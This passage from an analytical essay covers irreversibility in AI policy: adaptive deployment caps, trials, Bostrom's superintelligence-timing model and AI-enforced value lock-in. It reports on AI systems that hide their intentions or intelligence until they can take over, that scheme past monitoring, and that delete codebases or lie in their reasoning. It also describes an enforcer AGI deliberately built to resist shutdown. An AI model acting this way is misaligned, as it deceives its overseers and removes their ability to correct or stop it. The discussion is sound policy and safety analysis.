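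A critic of rapid deployment therefore has to show that AI might be dangerous and hard to withdraw, and that research could reveal the danger without wide use. Someone who favours speed on Gans's grounds has to show that wide use is needed to reveal the danger, or that people could easily withdraw the technology.

Governments can also influence *c* directly. Gans suggests funding several AI designs, because a regulator who discovers that the dominant design is harmful may otherwise have no usable alternative. He cites nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the choice of reactors and developers then stuck with it, although other designs might have been safer and more efficient.

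### A speed limit that moves with the news

In practice people probably learn both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for this in a model where a firm chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology in each period. The level can never fall. They justified this assumption in an earlier paper by arguing that people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how.

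The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and may know much more. It may also be biased, because it ignores harm to others or takes an outsized share of the gains, and the regulator doesn't know how strong this bias is. The regulator could tax or subsidise the firm, or restrict it in many other ways.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator uses its own information to work out what level of deployment it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and forbids the firm to exceed that level. Below the cap, the firm pays nothing and decides for itself how much to deploy. The regulator recalculates the cap as new information arrives.

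As a rough illustration, suppose that any harm has a 50% chance of coming to light within a year even without deployment, and that deployment adds its own independent chance, as before. The best cap on deployment in the first year is one third. The regulator lifts the cap entirely if no harm appears, but keeps it at one third if harm does appear, because the first year's deployment cannot be undone. The first-year cap would be two thirds if waiting alone could not reveal the harm, and zero if waiting alone had at least a two-thirds chance of revealing it.

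Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, no policy has a better worst case than the speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however biased it is. The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by controlling the technology itself. The speed limit guarantees that much because the firm is biased towards going further. Suppose the firm would gain 60 from a good result, while a bad result would cause a loss of 60, of which the firm would bear only 20. It would stop only if it thought the chance of success was below 25%, while society would want it to stop below 50%. So if the firm stops before reaching the cap, its private information must be bad enough that society would want it to stop too. If the information is only moderately bad, the firm goes up to the cap, which is no further than the regulator would have gone.

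A tax without a cap lacks this protection. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a firm that grows slightly more optimistic with each year that passes without disaster, always just enough to continue. A regulator with the same beliefs would have stopped. They show that society's losses in such cases can be unlimited, and they think the pattern fits sudden, large-scale harms, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology.

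Among policies that offer this guarantee at the outset, the speed limit is also the only one a regulator would never want to abandon later, provided that the technology has a finite number of levels. For example, a regulator might set the same cap and promise to reward firms for approaching it. Later, the regulator would prefer to cancel the reward, because a firm with bad news would stop sooner without it. Firms that foresee this have no reason to trust the promise. A plain cap involves no such promise, and although its level may change from year to year, the regulator keeps following the same rule.

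The guarantee is only as good as the regulator's judgement. If the regulator knows little, the level it would choose for itself may be poor, and a firm that knows more but doesn't care about the harm will go right up to that level.

### Enforcement and borders

In the theory, nobody exceeds the cap because the penalty is infinite. A real regulator would first have to define the level of deployment. It might measure this by users, computing power or the number of industries that use a system, but a firm could hold one of these steady while another grew. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

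Taxes are easier to collect than caps are to enforce, but their effect depends on what firms believe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that taxes fail when developers privately disagree with the regulator about the risk. Suppose a firm must pay 100 if its system causes a certain harm, which the regulator considers 10% likely. The regulator wants the firm to treat this as an expected cost of 10. A firm that thinks the chance is 1% expects a cost of only 1 and releases the system anyway.

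All three models also have a single authority setting policy, whereas AI policy is mostly national. Gans notes that countries can learn from each other's experience, which gives each a reason to let others go first. In the example with irreversible deployment and learning by doing, a country that deploys everything gets 10, while a second country that watches and then decides gets 30. If both wait, both get nothing.

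A country that waits to learn from another country's deployment can still be harmed by it, because a cyberattack can cross a border. The waiting country's own cap would not prevent this. Competition also creates pressure not to wait, since a country that fears falling behind may loosen its cap even though its regulator has had no good news about safety.

### Harm that appears too late

A cautious rollout helps only if harm becomes visible before the technology is in use almost everywhere. If chatbots in schools weaken skills that students need years later, the harm might not show until the first affected students start work, and by then almost every school could be using them.

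Worse, a regulator may wrongly take the absence of visible harm as evidence that AI is safe. In the example, suppose that a country deploys AI in two thirds of its economy and sees no harm. If harmful AI would have shown its harm by then with probability two thirds, the chance that AI is harmful falls from 50% to 25%, and it makes sense to deploy AI in the rest of the economy. If the harm takes longer to appear, the chance is still 50%, but a regulator who overlooks the delay lifts the cap anyway.

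Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can handle slow harms of this kind, because in the model a side effect may become visible only after enough time at a high level of use. But the regulator has to know that such a delay is possible and allow for it when setting the cap.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the call seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The lack of significant harm is evidence against dangers that should have appeared by then, but it is little evidence about dangers that need more capable systems or more time. Several of the accidents with AI agents described earlier also happened after they wrote.

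### Has anyone reversed AI adoption?

Companies have reversed job cuts. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service roles in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while the union said calls were rising and staff were working overtime. On 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted its assessment had been wrong.

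IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that the payments company Klarna began recruiting human agents again in 2025 after relying too much on a chatbot, though it still uses AI for routine enquiries. Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years after AI quality checks disappointed, but it has not said that all of them had lost their jobs because of AI. In a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI and then rehired for it. That figure is a share of managers, not companies, and Robert Half has a commercial interest in the finding. Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* notes that AI-related layoffs continue elsewhere, including at Oracle, which is cutting 21,000 jobs and says AI is part of the reason.

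These cases show that a company can correct a staffing mistake within weeks or years. Klarna and Ford brought people back to work alongside AI, so the cases don't show a sector giving it up. The bad service or missed defects also hurt the companies themselves, which gave them a strong reason to act. The models mainly concern harm to outsiders, and a firm has much less reason to stop using AI when it profits and others are harmed.

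Even staffing reversals are often incomplete. Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* that the research firm Forrester expects employers to reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, but by hiring workers abroad or at lower pay. The person who lost the job may not consider it restored, even if the employer does.

Deployment may also become harder to reverse over time. Ford's AI tools lacked knowledge that experienced engineers had never written down, but Ford could still find people who had it. IBM, which plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, worries about a future shortage of experienced staff. Its head of human resources said that without new junior staff, there would be nobody to promote in three to five years. A company that stops training people can reverse that decision in a day, but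 its new staff will need years to gain experience.

### Trying AI on a few people first

A regulator can require a trial as a middle course between waiting and full deployment. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator either allow a system's release at once or have the developer test it on a limited group of users. The regulator then uses the test results to approve wider release or order the system's withdrawal. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society even though the regulator never learns what the developer believes about the risk.

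How large the trial must be depends on how quickly information accumulates. Guerreiro and colleagues write the chance that a trial with *m* users produces useful information as

(*m*/*κ*)^*α*

where *κ* is the number of users that makes it certain and *α* is between 0 and 1. Suppose that *κ* is a million and the trial has 10,000 users. With *α* at 0.5, the chance is 10%, but with *α* at 0.1, it is 63%. In the irreversible version of the example, if certainty takes the whole economy and *α* is 0.1, the best trial covers about 15% of it and is worth 22.6. This is much better than the 13.3 available when the chance rises only in proportion to use.

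Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also prefers small experiments, run while people can still limit the damage, to a pause. In 2015 Britain introduced "sandboxes", in which companies try out products on limited numbers of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted them. The United States and Germany run similar programmes for driverless cars, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

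Some developers hold trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. They recall that when they first presented their paper, many people found such voluntary trials implausible. Still, the paper's model predicts that developers will test less than society would like, because they don't bear all of the harm.

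Firms also have a selfish reason to start small. In Tewari's model, a company that installs today's AI throughout its business may capture only a fraction of later improvements, so faster progress can favour a pilot over a full rollout. But a firm whose system is easy to upgrade would not have this reason to hold back, even if deployment could harm the public.

Small trials work best for detecting harms that each user experiences separately, such as dangerous medical advice. They are much less informative about harms that depend on how many people use a system. If 10,000 people get their news from an AI system, the effect on an election may be too small to measure, even if the same system would change the result once most voters used it. To catch these harms, a regulator has to raise the cap on users in steps and wait long enough after each one for the effects to appear, but the step that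 reveals the harm may still be irreversible.

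## When to launch superintelligence

Expanding a technology in steps works only if people survive the step that reveals the harm. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody would survive the launch of a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die* explains that they believe nobody knows how to make an advanced AI act in human interests, so any superintelligence built with something like current techniques would kill everyone. They want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs, and research into better algorithms.

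The argument for delay doesn't depend on certainty. People who wait too long can still launch the following year, but if they launch too early and fail, they can't try again. The choice about the redwood forest had the same structure, except that a failed launch would also kill everyone.

### Only one attempt

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that people who get superhuman AI wrong on the first try won't be able to learn from their failure, as engineers usually do, because they will be dead. He thought making such systems safe could easily take 30 years or more, half the time researchers had needed to bring AI to its state in 2023.

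*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into two periods, in a passage quoted by a commenter on the online essay *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before a certain point, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist people who try to change its goals. After that point, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Researchers can safely test only the earlier systems, but their methods have to work on the later ones.

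Yudkowsky and Soares compare launching a superintelligence to making your colleague Bob the dictator of a country. If Bob first behaved well as the mock dictator of a town, that would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the job. Researchers could instead examine an AI's internal workings, or trick it into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that interpreting the results would require a theory of how AI minds work and change as they become more capable, and that the first real test of that theory would be an AI that could actually take over.

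In the discussion of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026), a commenter defines a critical try as an attempt that is likely to prevent further ones. Deflecting an approaching asteroid is different, because people may have time to send a second mission if the first fails. Another commenter compares two spacecraft. Engineers lost a Viking probe as soon as they lost their only way to correct it. They lost Mars Observer because vapour built up for 11 months and no sensor detected it. A superintelligence might both hide a problem and block any attempt to correct it.

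Having only one attempt does not make failure likely. As a third commenter points out, each side in a war may get only one attempt, and one side often succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore also show that the problem is very hard. A review in Lawfare calls their thesis unproven because it depends on how hard it is to align an AI with human goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

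### Learning from weaker systems

An alignment researcher in the *Non-Review* discussion expects people to learn a great deal before launching superintelligence, because they would first work with many Bobs, each slightly more capable than the last. The Bobs would start with an intern's work, then manage teams, and perhaps later run a town and a province. For disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher thinks this very unlikely and expects increasingly large failures along the way. If disaster still followed, people would have missed many chances to prevent it.

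The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has similarly written that people can learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that nobody denies this, and that the dispute is over whether people will learn enough.

They also argue that gradual progress doesn't remove the dividing line. However small the steps, some system will be the first that could take over, and the first with a realistic reason to try. Researchers may have caught a dozen weaker models scheming and improved their monitoring each time, but they cannot repeat the final test if the monitoring fails. A capable system that expects to win later has a reason to behave well until then. Another commenter says growing failures are already visible and developers patch each one without fixing the underlying problem.

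The disagreement is largely about how different the first dangerous system will be from earlier ones. One commenter observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a good analogy for faults that an AI would show whether or not it could take over, such as carelessness with files, and gradual progress should reveal most of these. The analogy is poor when the AI has a reason to hide a fault until it can take over.

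One sceptic would be more optimistic if developers could stop today's models from deleting codebases and lying in their written reasoning. But another commenter warns that a falling failure rate wouldn't prove progress, since the underlying problem may remain.

### The cost of never launching

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects that the argument for delay leaves out the people who will die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom says one could equally claim that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

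His model counts only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them an average of 1,400 years. After a failed launch, everyone dies immediately. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching now raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, and therefore *x* < 97.1%

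If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33.3%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 66.7% for 60 years and 98.6% for 1,400 years.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. They don't show that anyone should launch at a 97% risk, because waiting for the risk to fall may be better than either.

### How long to wait

Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk of a failed launch is *P*, and safety research reduces it at a rate *k*. At any moment, a short further delay has the following effects on each person's expected years of life, per year of delay:

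Gain: *k* × *P* × 1,400 + 1

Loss: *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) × 1,400

The gain comes from a safer launch, plus the time people live while they wait. The loss comes from people who die before a launch that would have saved them. If the risk is 50% and *k* is 0.1, the gain is 71 and the loss is 17.5, so waiting is better. As the risk falls, the gain shrinks and the loss grows. They are equal when

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

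The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to this level. If the risk is already lower, waiting does more harm than good.

| Rate of safety progress, *k* | Risk at which to launch | Wait, starting from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years |

The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting is not worthwhile if progress is very slow and need not last long if it is very fast. With *k* at 0.1, waiting 9.5 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 899, although 21% of the people now alive die before the launch. The survivors then face a 19% risk that the superintelligence kills them all.

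Bostrom's appendix gives the same result as a waiting time, where *p*₀ is the risk today:

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

His tables give progress as the percentage by which the risk falls each year. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to a *k* of 0.105, for which both the formula and the table give a wait of 9.4 years. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found one error. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

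That corrected figure is close to the 30 years that Yudkowsky thought safety might take. Bostrom's own model could therefore justify a long delay for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. But under the model, people would then launch at a 69% risk because further safety progress was too slow to justify the deaths that would occur while they waited, whereas Yudkowsky wants to wait until people have solved the problem.

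Another commenter objects that 1,400 years is an arbitrary figure, and that a much longer life would make the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. But even if people lived forever after a successful launch, the formula would shorten the 9.5-year wait only to 9.2 years. Assuming a shorter life changes the wait much more. If success gave people only 60 years, the wait would be 20 years with *k* at 0.1, and 74 years instead of none with *k* at 0.01. The case for launching early therefore depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing.

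Bostrom also adds other considerations, one at a time. The table shows the recommended wait starting from a 50% risk, and each column after the first includes the changes from the columns before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Life after launch twice as good | Extra years worth less in a long life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
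| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

With fast safety progress, these value judgements barely change the answer. With slow progress, they decide whether to launch now or wait a generation.

### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Nobody can yet launch a superintelligence, so Bostrom separates the time it takes to build one from any pause before full deployment. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building it quickly and then taking time before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the capability exists, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easiest problems.

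As an invented example, suppose the risk is 50% when the system first exists and falls with *k* at 3 for three months, at 1 for the next year and at 0.1 after that. The risk is then 24% after three months and 9% after fifteen. When *k* drops to 0.1, the rule is to launch at any risk below 19%, so the best pause ends after fifteen months. The same fifteen months of work before the system existed, with *k* at 0.1, would have lowered the risk only from 50% to 44%. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years, and in some it is worth speeding up development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

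Bostrom also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. At a constant risk of 95%, it would pass three tests in a row only once in 8,000 attempts. At a 10% risk it would do so 73% of the time, and at a 20% risk 51% of the time. Such tests can rule out a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They have quasi-option value because the best plan depends on their results. Instead of fixing a date in advance, developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it fails.

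The argument from one attempt is a serious objection to this part of the model. A system that behaves well only because it can't yet take over would pass the tests and look safer than it is. Yudkowsky and Soares also draw the dividing line at the point where a system could succeed in taking over, which might come while it is still in the laboratory. AI agents under test have already reached outside systems. If a superintelligence could do the same, developing it quickly would bring the danger forward, and the pause would begin too late.

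Developers may also fail to notice that it is time to pause. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for saying that people in the field would know if AI reached the level of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Häggström replies that a misaligned system might hide its intelligence. One commenter calls Bostrom's plan the "Tokyo Drift strategy", in which a driver accelerates towards a cliff and turns at the last second.

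### Who and what the model leaves out

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, who carried enormous weight in Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom openly sets them aside, but Häggström thinks this lets him argue for speed while denying that he recommends it.

Even modest concern for future people can delay the launch by years. A commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this moves the launch from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch falls from 19% to 6% by Bostrom's formula.

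In his replies to commenters, Bostrom says he considers the focus on existing people one part of a more plausible view and would not endorse it as a complete view. He notes that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people in the distant future. But someone can care more about living people and still think extinction would be much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

Another commenter asks what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. People with 40 years left would have raised their remaining life expectancy to 70 years by accepting a gamble with a 5% chance of living 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. If any generation had taken that gamble and lost, nobody would be alive today.

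In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies also counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom accepts this in a footnote, saying that the risk could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter points out that most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet a 97% chance that everyone dies may be worse, since the plan's survivors could at least have descendants. Bostrom replies that the 97% limit concerns only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He adds that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same.

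Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objects that people want things the model doesn't measure, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom answers that although concern for children favours waiting, concern for ageing parents favours speed, and that AI could help people understand the world. Häggström wants developers to get consent from a solid majority of the world's population before they launch, but Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. A defender of speed could point out that the people who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either.

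Existing people's interests also conflict. With a 50% risk and *k* at 0.1, the best launch date for someone with 10 years left would be within a month, while someone with 70 years left would do best to wait 14 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off, who include many old and sick people, favours an earlier launch. But this assumes they would receive the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

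Several commenters ask why the only alternative to superintelligence is dying at the usual age. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) or in medicine against ageing would justify a longer wait. In his simple model, cutting the death rate before launch by 90% lengthens the wait from 9.5 years to about 34. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although few things would change his answer more.

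### Whether people can end a delay

The argument from irreversibility depends on people being able to end a delay whenever they choose. They can lift a ban, but this won't bring back anyone who died while it was in force. The delay is therefore as irreversible as a failed launch for those people, though not for humanity as a whole if somebody later launches superintelligence.

Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He compares it to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. The people in charge might also always be healthy and middle-aged, and so always have personal reasons to delay further. A commenter argues that Bostrom's own model has this fault, because if the recommended delay is three years today, it will be three years again next year. This is wrong as long as safety improves, because the recommended delay depends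 on the current risk. After one year, a 9.5-year wait becomes an 8.5-year wait.

The restraint on heritable gene editing is mixed evidence about hardening. Many countries have written the restraint into law, but companies are already preparing for it to end.

Ending a ban may also not restore the choice that existed before it. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ends. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, expect the same from a ban that covers only deployment. Investors could keep funding research during the ban, and companies would then release highly capable systems all at once without having tested them gradually in the real world.

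Sterri and Skjelbred support a long-lasting ban on frontier research itself, and ask how supporters could win one. They doubt other philosophers' proposal to use AI accidents as warnings, because a small accident may look like a fixable fault, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive AI may cause none before it can take over. They suggest mobilising workers who lose their jobs to automation, but admit that this strategy is ethically dubious, since it would mean allowing the job losses. A movement that wanted to protect jobs might also suppress safety research. In Bostrom's model, *k* would then fall towards zero and the delay would gain very little.

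Much depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom compares three kinds:

| Kind of pause | How it ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | The lead may be only a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Work may move abroad or into military programmes |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | The parties agree to lift it | It may become permanent, or members may cheat |

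He finds the first kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement system and ends by itself. But it may end too soon. In the earlier example, a developer with a six-month lead could lower the risk from 50% to 18%. Nine more months would halve the remaining risk, but only if the developer's rivals also agreed to wait.

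## Fixing values and power for good

A treaty that made every developer wait would need an enforcer strong enough to stop cheating in any country. If advanced AI did the enforcing, it might run indefinitely with the same goals, and the people who wrote its instructions could decide how everyone lived for as long as it ran. This danger would remain even if superintelligence were launched and did exactly what its owners wanted.

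In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that lock-in happens when the range of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of the world becomes much narrower. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might later change many times, yet the distant future could still depend on which country had won. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers this definition to one that requires that nobody can change the prevailing values, rules or holders of power for a very long time, because rulers may be free to change a society but never want to. He accepts that the definition he prefers leaves no sharp line between lock-in and the ordinary influence of the past. Riedel's earlier, stricter definition in *What is lock-in* requires a single highest authority in the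 world whose values never change.

### A constitution enforced by AI

MacAskill summarises the procedure from *AGI and Lock-in* for a world with one dominant power, which might be a country, a company or an alliance. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the intellectual work that people do. The dominant power writes a constitution, as complicated as it likes, and takes four steps:

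1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself, or the police and army might consist of machines that obey the constitution, consult the AGI about unclear cases and stop anyone from building machines that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places.
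4. As the enforcers learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Engineers already know how to do the copying. Suppose that each stored copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, and that once a year a program compares three copies and resets them all to the majority value. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies have flipped:

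3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With 51 copies, the chance that a given bit goes wrong in a given year is about 2 × 10⁻³⁸. If a large AI model takes up ten trillion bits, the chance that any bit goes wrong in a billion years is about one in five quadrillion. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war, a software fault or a disloyal engineer could corrupt most of them together. Error correction also preserves any mistake in the original.

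The other steps depend much more on conjecture:

| Step | What exists today | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the goals down | Written constitutions for AI models | Wording that stays clear in situations nobody foresaw |
| Giving an AGI those goals | Training that makes models usually follow written principles | The AGI itself, and a reliable way to set its goals |
| Enforcement | Mass surveillance and armed drones | Police and armies that need no human cooperation |
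| Copying | Digital storage with error correction | Protecting every site from sabotage for millions of years |
| Checking the enforcers | Reloading a saved model | Detecting changed goals in systems that have learned more than the original |

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the best-known example of the first step, and Reason (2026) describes an industry that now uses constitutional language far more openly. But Anthropic has revised the document, and a lock-in would have to prevent such revisions.

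Setting the AGI's goals is the least certain step. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to do this, nobody can build the constitution either, though an AI with goals that no one chose might preserve those goals in the same way. The checking is also doubtful, because the original AGI knows only what it knew when its makers saved it. To judge a technology invented ten thousand years later, it would have to learn, and its own goals might drift as it learned.

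Such an enforcer also can't be corrigible to later generations, because if they could correct it or shut it down, they could end the order it protects. Its designers would therefore have to deliberately build in the resistance to shutdown that Soares and colleagues were trying to remove.

The same method could bind two countries to a treaty. Each would need proof that all of the other's military and police machines obeyed the treaty. MacAskill thinks such proof is possible in principle if researchers learn to read a system's goals from its weights. Both countries might want a binding treaty to avoid a war.

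### Removing death, succession and surprise

Rulers have so far had to leave power to successors with different aims. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. He could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. In reality, Stalin died in 1953, and his successor Khrushchev denounced him three years later. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect for rulers who kept their biological bodies.

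Even rulers who accepted death could choose the values of the next generation. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, built to specification, and parents might eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator would then have little need for informers, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime. Like the people in an overwritten history, they would have no reason to miss what came before. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances as older scientists die and younger scientists with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a free society that designed its children to share its opinions could stop that progress even without a dictator.

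People might also alter themselves to make their values permanent. A believer could become unable to doubt their religion, or a party member could make their loyalty permanent to prove their commitment. Some of these changes would last because the person would not want to undo them, as when someone chooses both to obey a teacher and to want to keep obeying. The same techniques could also make values less stable, since people who can rewrite their preferences can change them faster than any earlier generation. Which effect is larger depends on who controls the techniques.

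Regimes have also fallen to events their rulers didn't expect. New inventions upset existing powers, but MacAskill thinks this would stop if people eventually discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Better forecasting would reduce blunders and give warning of floods and epidemics. A single world power would have no foreign rivals.

Several powers could also coexist permanently if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found a way past them, but the distances between stars might give a lasting one. Whoever first claimed a star system could then keep it. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would provide enough energy to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. The first claims might therefore come soon after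 superintelligence.

In response to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, one reader asks whether immortal powers with conflicting values would keep fighting. If they did, natural selection among them would keep changing which values prevailed, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. This is a good objection unless defence is dominant, and nobody knows whether it would be.

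### From ten years in power to permanent rule

A regime need not be able to last forever on the day it takes power. In MacAskill's example, a world government that is secure for ten years uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, and uses those to gain another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose that the risk of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance that the regime never loses power is

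0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

If the risk instead stays at 10% in every period, the regime is certain to fall eventually. But because each period is twice as long as the last, it has a 48% chance of surviving the first seven, which together last 1,270 years.

The historical evidence is mostly against permanent lock-in, since rulers have often tried to make their values permanent and have rarely succeeded. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. The Khmer Rouge banned religion in Cambodia, but a Vietnamese invasion removed them from power in less than four years. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied several hundred premodern states and found that the risk of a state's ending rose for roughly its first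 two centuries and then levelled off. That risk would have to keep falling for a state to have a real chance of lasting forever.

Destroying a belief system has had more lasting effects. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Among lasting institutions, the US Constitution best supports MacAskill's case, because it has preserved recognisable liberal values for more than two centuries. It did so partly by allowing amendments, including the one that abolished slavery.

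MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. A succession ended Mary's policy and a foreign army ended the Khmer Rouge's, and MacAskill's list of technologies includes a remedy for each. Past decay is therefore weak evidence about a regime that had every technology on the list, but a regime would need them all to last. A regime with a 0.1% risk of collapse each year lasts 1,000 years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it must keep its total yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million, including the risk from causes that nobody has thought of.

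Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as a weak point of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is also unsure, and guesses that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. A thousand-year lock-in is more plausible than a billion-year one, and would still continue long after everyone who agreed to it had died.

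### Permanence as part of the definition

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Both definitions therefore include irreversibility, and both measure the loss against what humanity could have become over its whole future.

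Extinction meets the definition, and so does a permanent tyranny, even one with billions of healthy subjects. A tyranny that fell after 10,000 years might cause more misery than all of earlier history, but it would not meet the definition unless it had also ruined the prospects of everyone who came later. People living under a tyranny couldn't tell whether it was permanent.

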